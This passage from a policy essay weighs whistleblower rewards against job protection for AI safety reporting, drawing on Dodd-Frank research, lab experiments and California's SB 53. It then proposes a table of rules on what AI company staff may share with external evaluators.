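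The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offered similar rewards for reporting securities fraud to the SEC. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared companies whose employees gained a new incentive from the law with companies whose employees already had one under state law. Accounting fraud became 12% to 22% less likely at the companies with the new incentive. This is stronger evidence than a count of reports because it measures wrongdoing. But researchers can count only the frauds that come to light, so some of the fall could be due to companies hiding fraud better.

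Rewards also attract poor reports, as curl's maintainers found with their bug bounty. SEC staff had to read about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. The SEC paid $255 million to 47 whistleblowers that year, though many of the other tips may also have been useful.

Researchers can measure false reports directly in laboratory experiments because they know who has broken the rules. Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider had participants play managers, employees and prosecutors. When employees could get protection just by saying they believed something was wrong, they made more true reports but also more false ones, some of them to avoid being fired for poor work. Prosecutors then had less reason to investigate, which weakened deterrence. Protection that depended on facts reduced the problem.

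In another experiment, Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo found that money made participants more willing to report a manager who broke the law, without substantially reducing their other motives for reporting. Participants in both experiments risked only small sums, whereas an AI researcher who reports her employer could lose her career, so the results are better evidence of the direction of these effects than of their size.

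Existing whistleblower rewards would be hard to copy for AI safety, because they pay a share of the money governments recover. If a dangerous model has not yet hurt anybody, there is no money to share. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation but offers no reward. Even if California paid whistleblowers 30% of the fine, they would get at most $300,000 per violation, which may be less than a year's pay for a senior AI researcher. Protecting that researcher's job and income would probably encourage reporting more than a reward would.

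### Confidentiality and conversations with evaluators

Leaks can help competitors or attackers, and OpenAI had another reason to worry about them in September 2026. Authorities had recently arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging a room where executives met, according to the Free Press Journal. An employee who shares a secret with a trusted researcher cannot control what happens to it next, and self-deleting messages leave no record of what she shared.

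A rule that bans staff from sharing anything confidential also stops them from disclosing hidden safety failures, and it leaves employees whose job is to talk to outsiders unsure what they may say. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations. That request is reasonable whoever is right about the dismissals.

A company could sort information by type and recipient, for example like this:

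| Information | Evaluator with a written agreement | Other outside safety groups |
|---|---|---|
| Test results, incident records and gaps in monitoring | Allowed | Allowed with written approval |
| Model designs and training methods | Allowed on the company's own systems, if relevant to the evaluation | Not allowed |
| Passwords, model files and customers' personal data | Only through the security team | Not allowed |
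| A concern about safety or pressure to mislead evaluators | Always allowed | Allowed without confidential details |

An employee who was unsure could ask a named person outside her team and get a written answer within a working day. She could tell the evaluator that she was waiting for an answer, so a slow reply would not hide a problem. Conversations about the company's secrets would use a channel that keeps records, but she could still report a concern privately. If the company changed a rule, the change would apply only to later conversations.

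The company should also separate honest mistakes from deliberate leaks, as just-culture policies do with errors. Before dismissing anyone who worked with evaluators, the company could have a board committee review the evidence and hear the employee's side. The committee could then tell staff and the evaluator which rule the person had broken, without revealing the confidential information.

These rules would not prevent every dispute, because an engineer can hardly explain why a new design is dangerous without describing some of it, and those details may be confidential. But if OpenAI had given Korbak written rules before he began work with METR, the company could have pointed to any rule he broke, or he could have shown that he had followed them.
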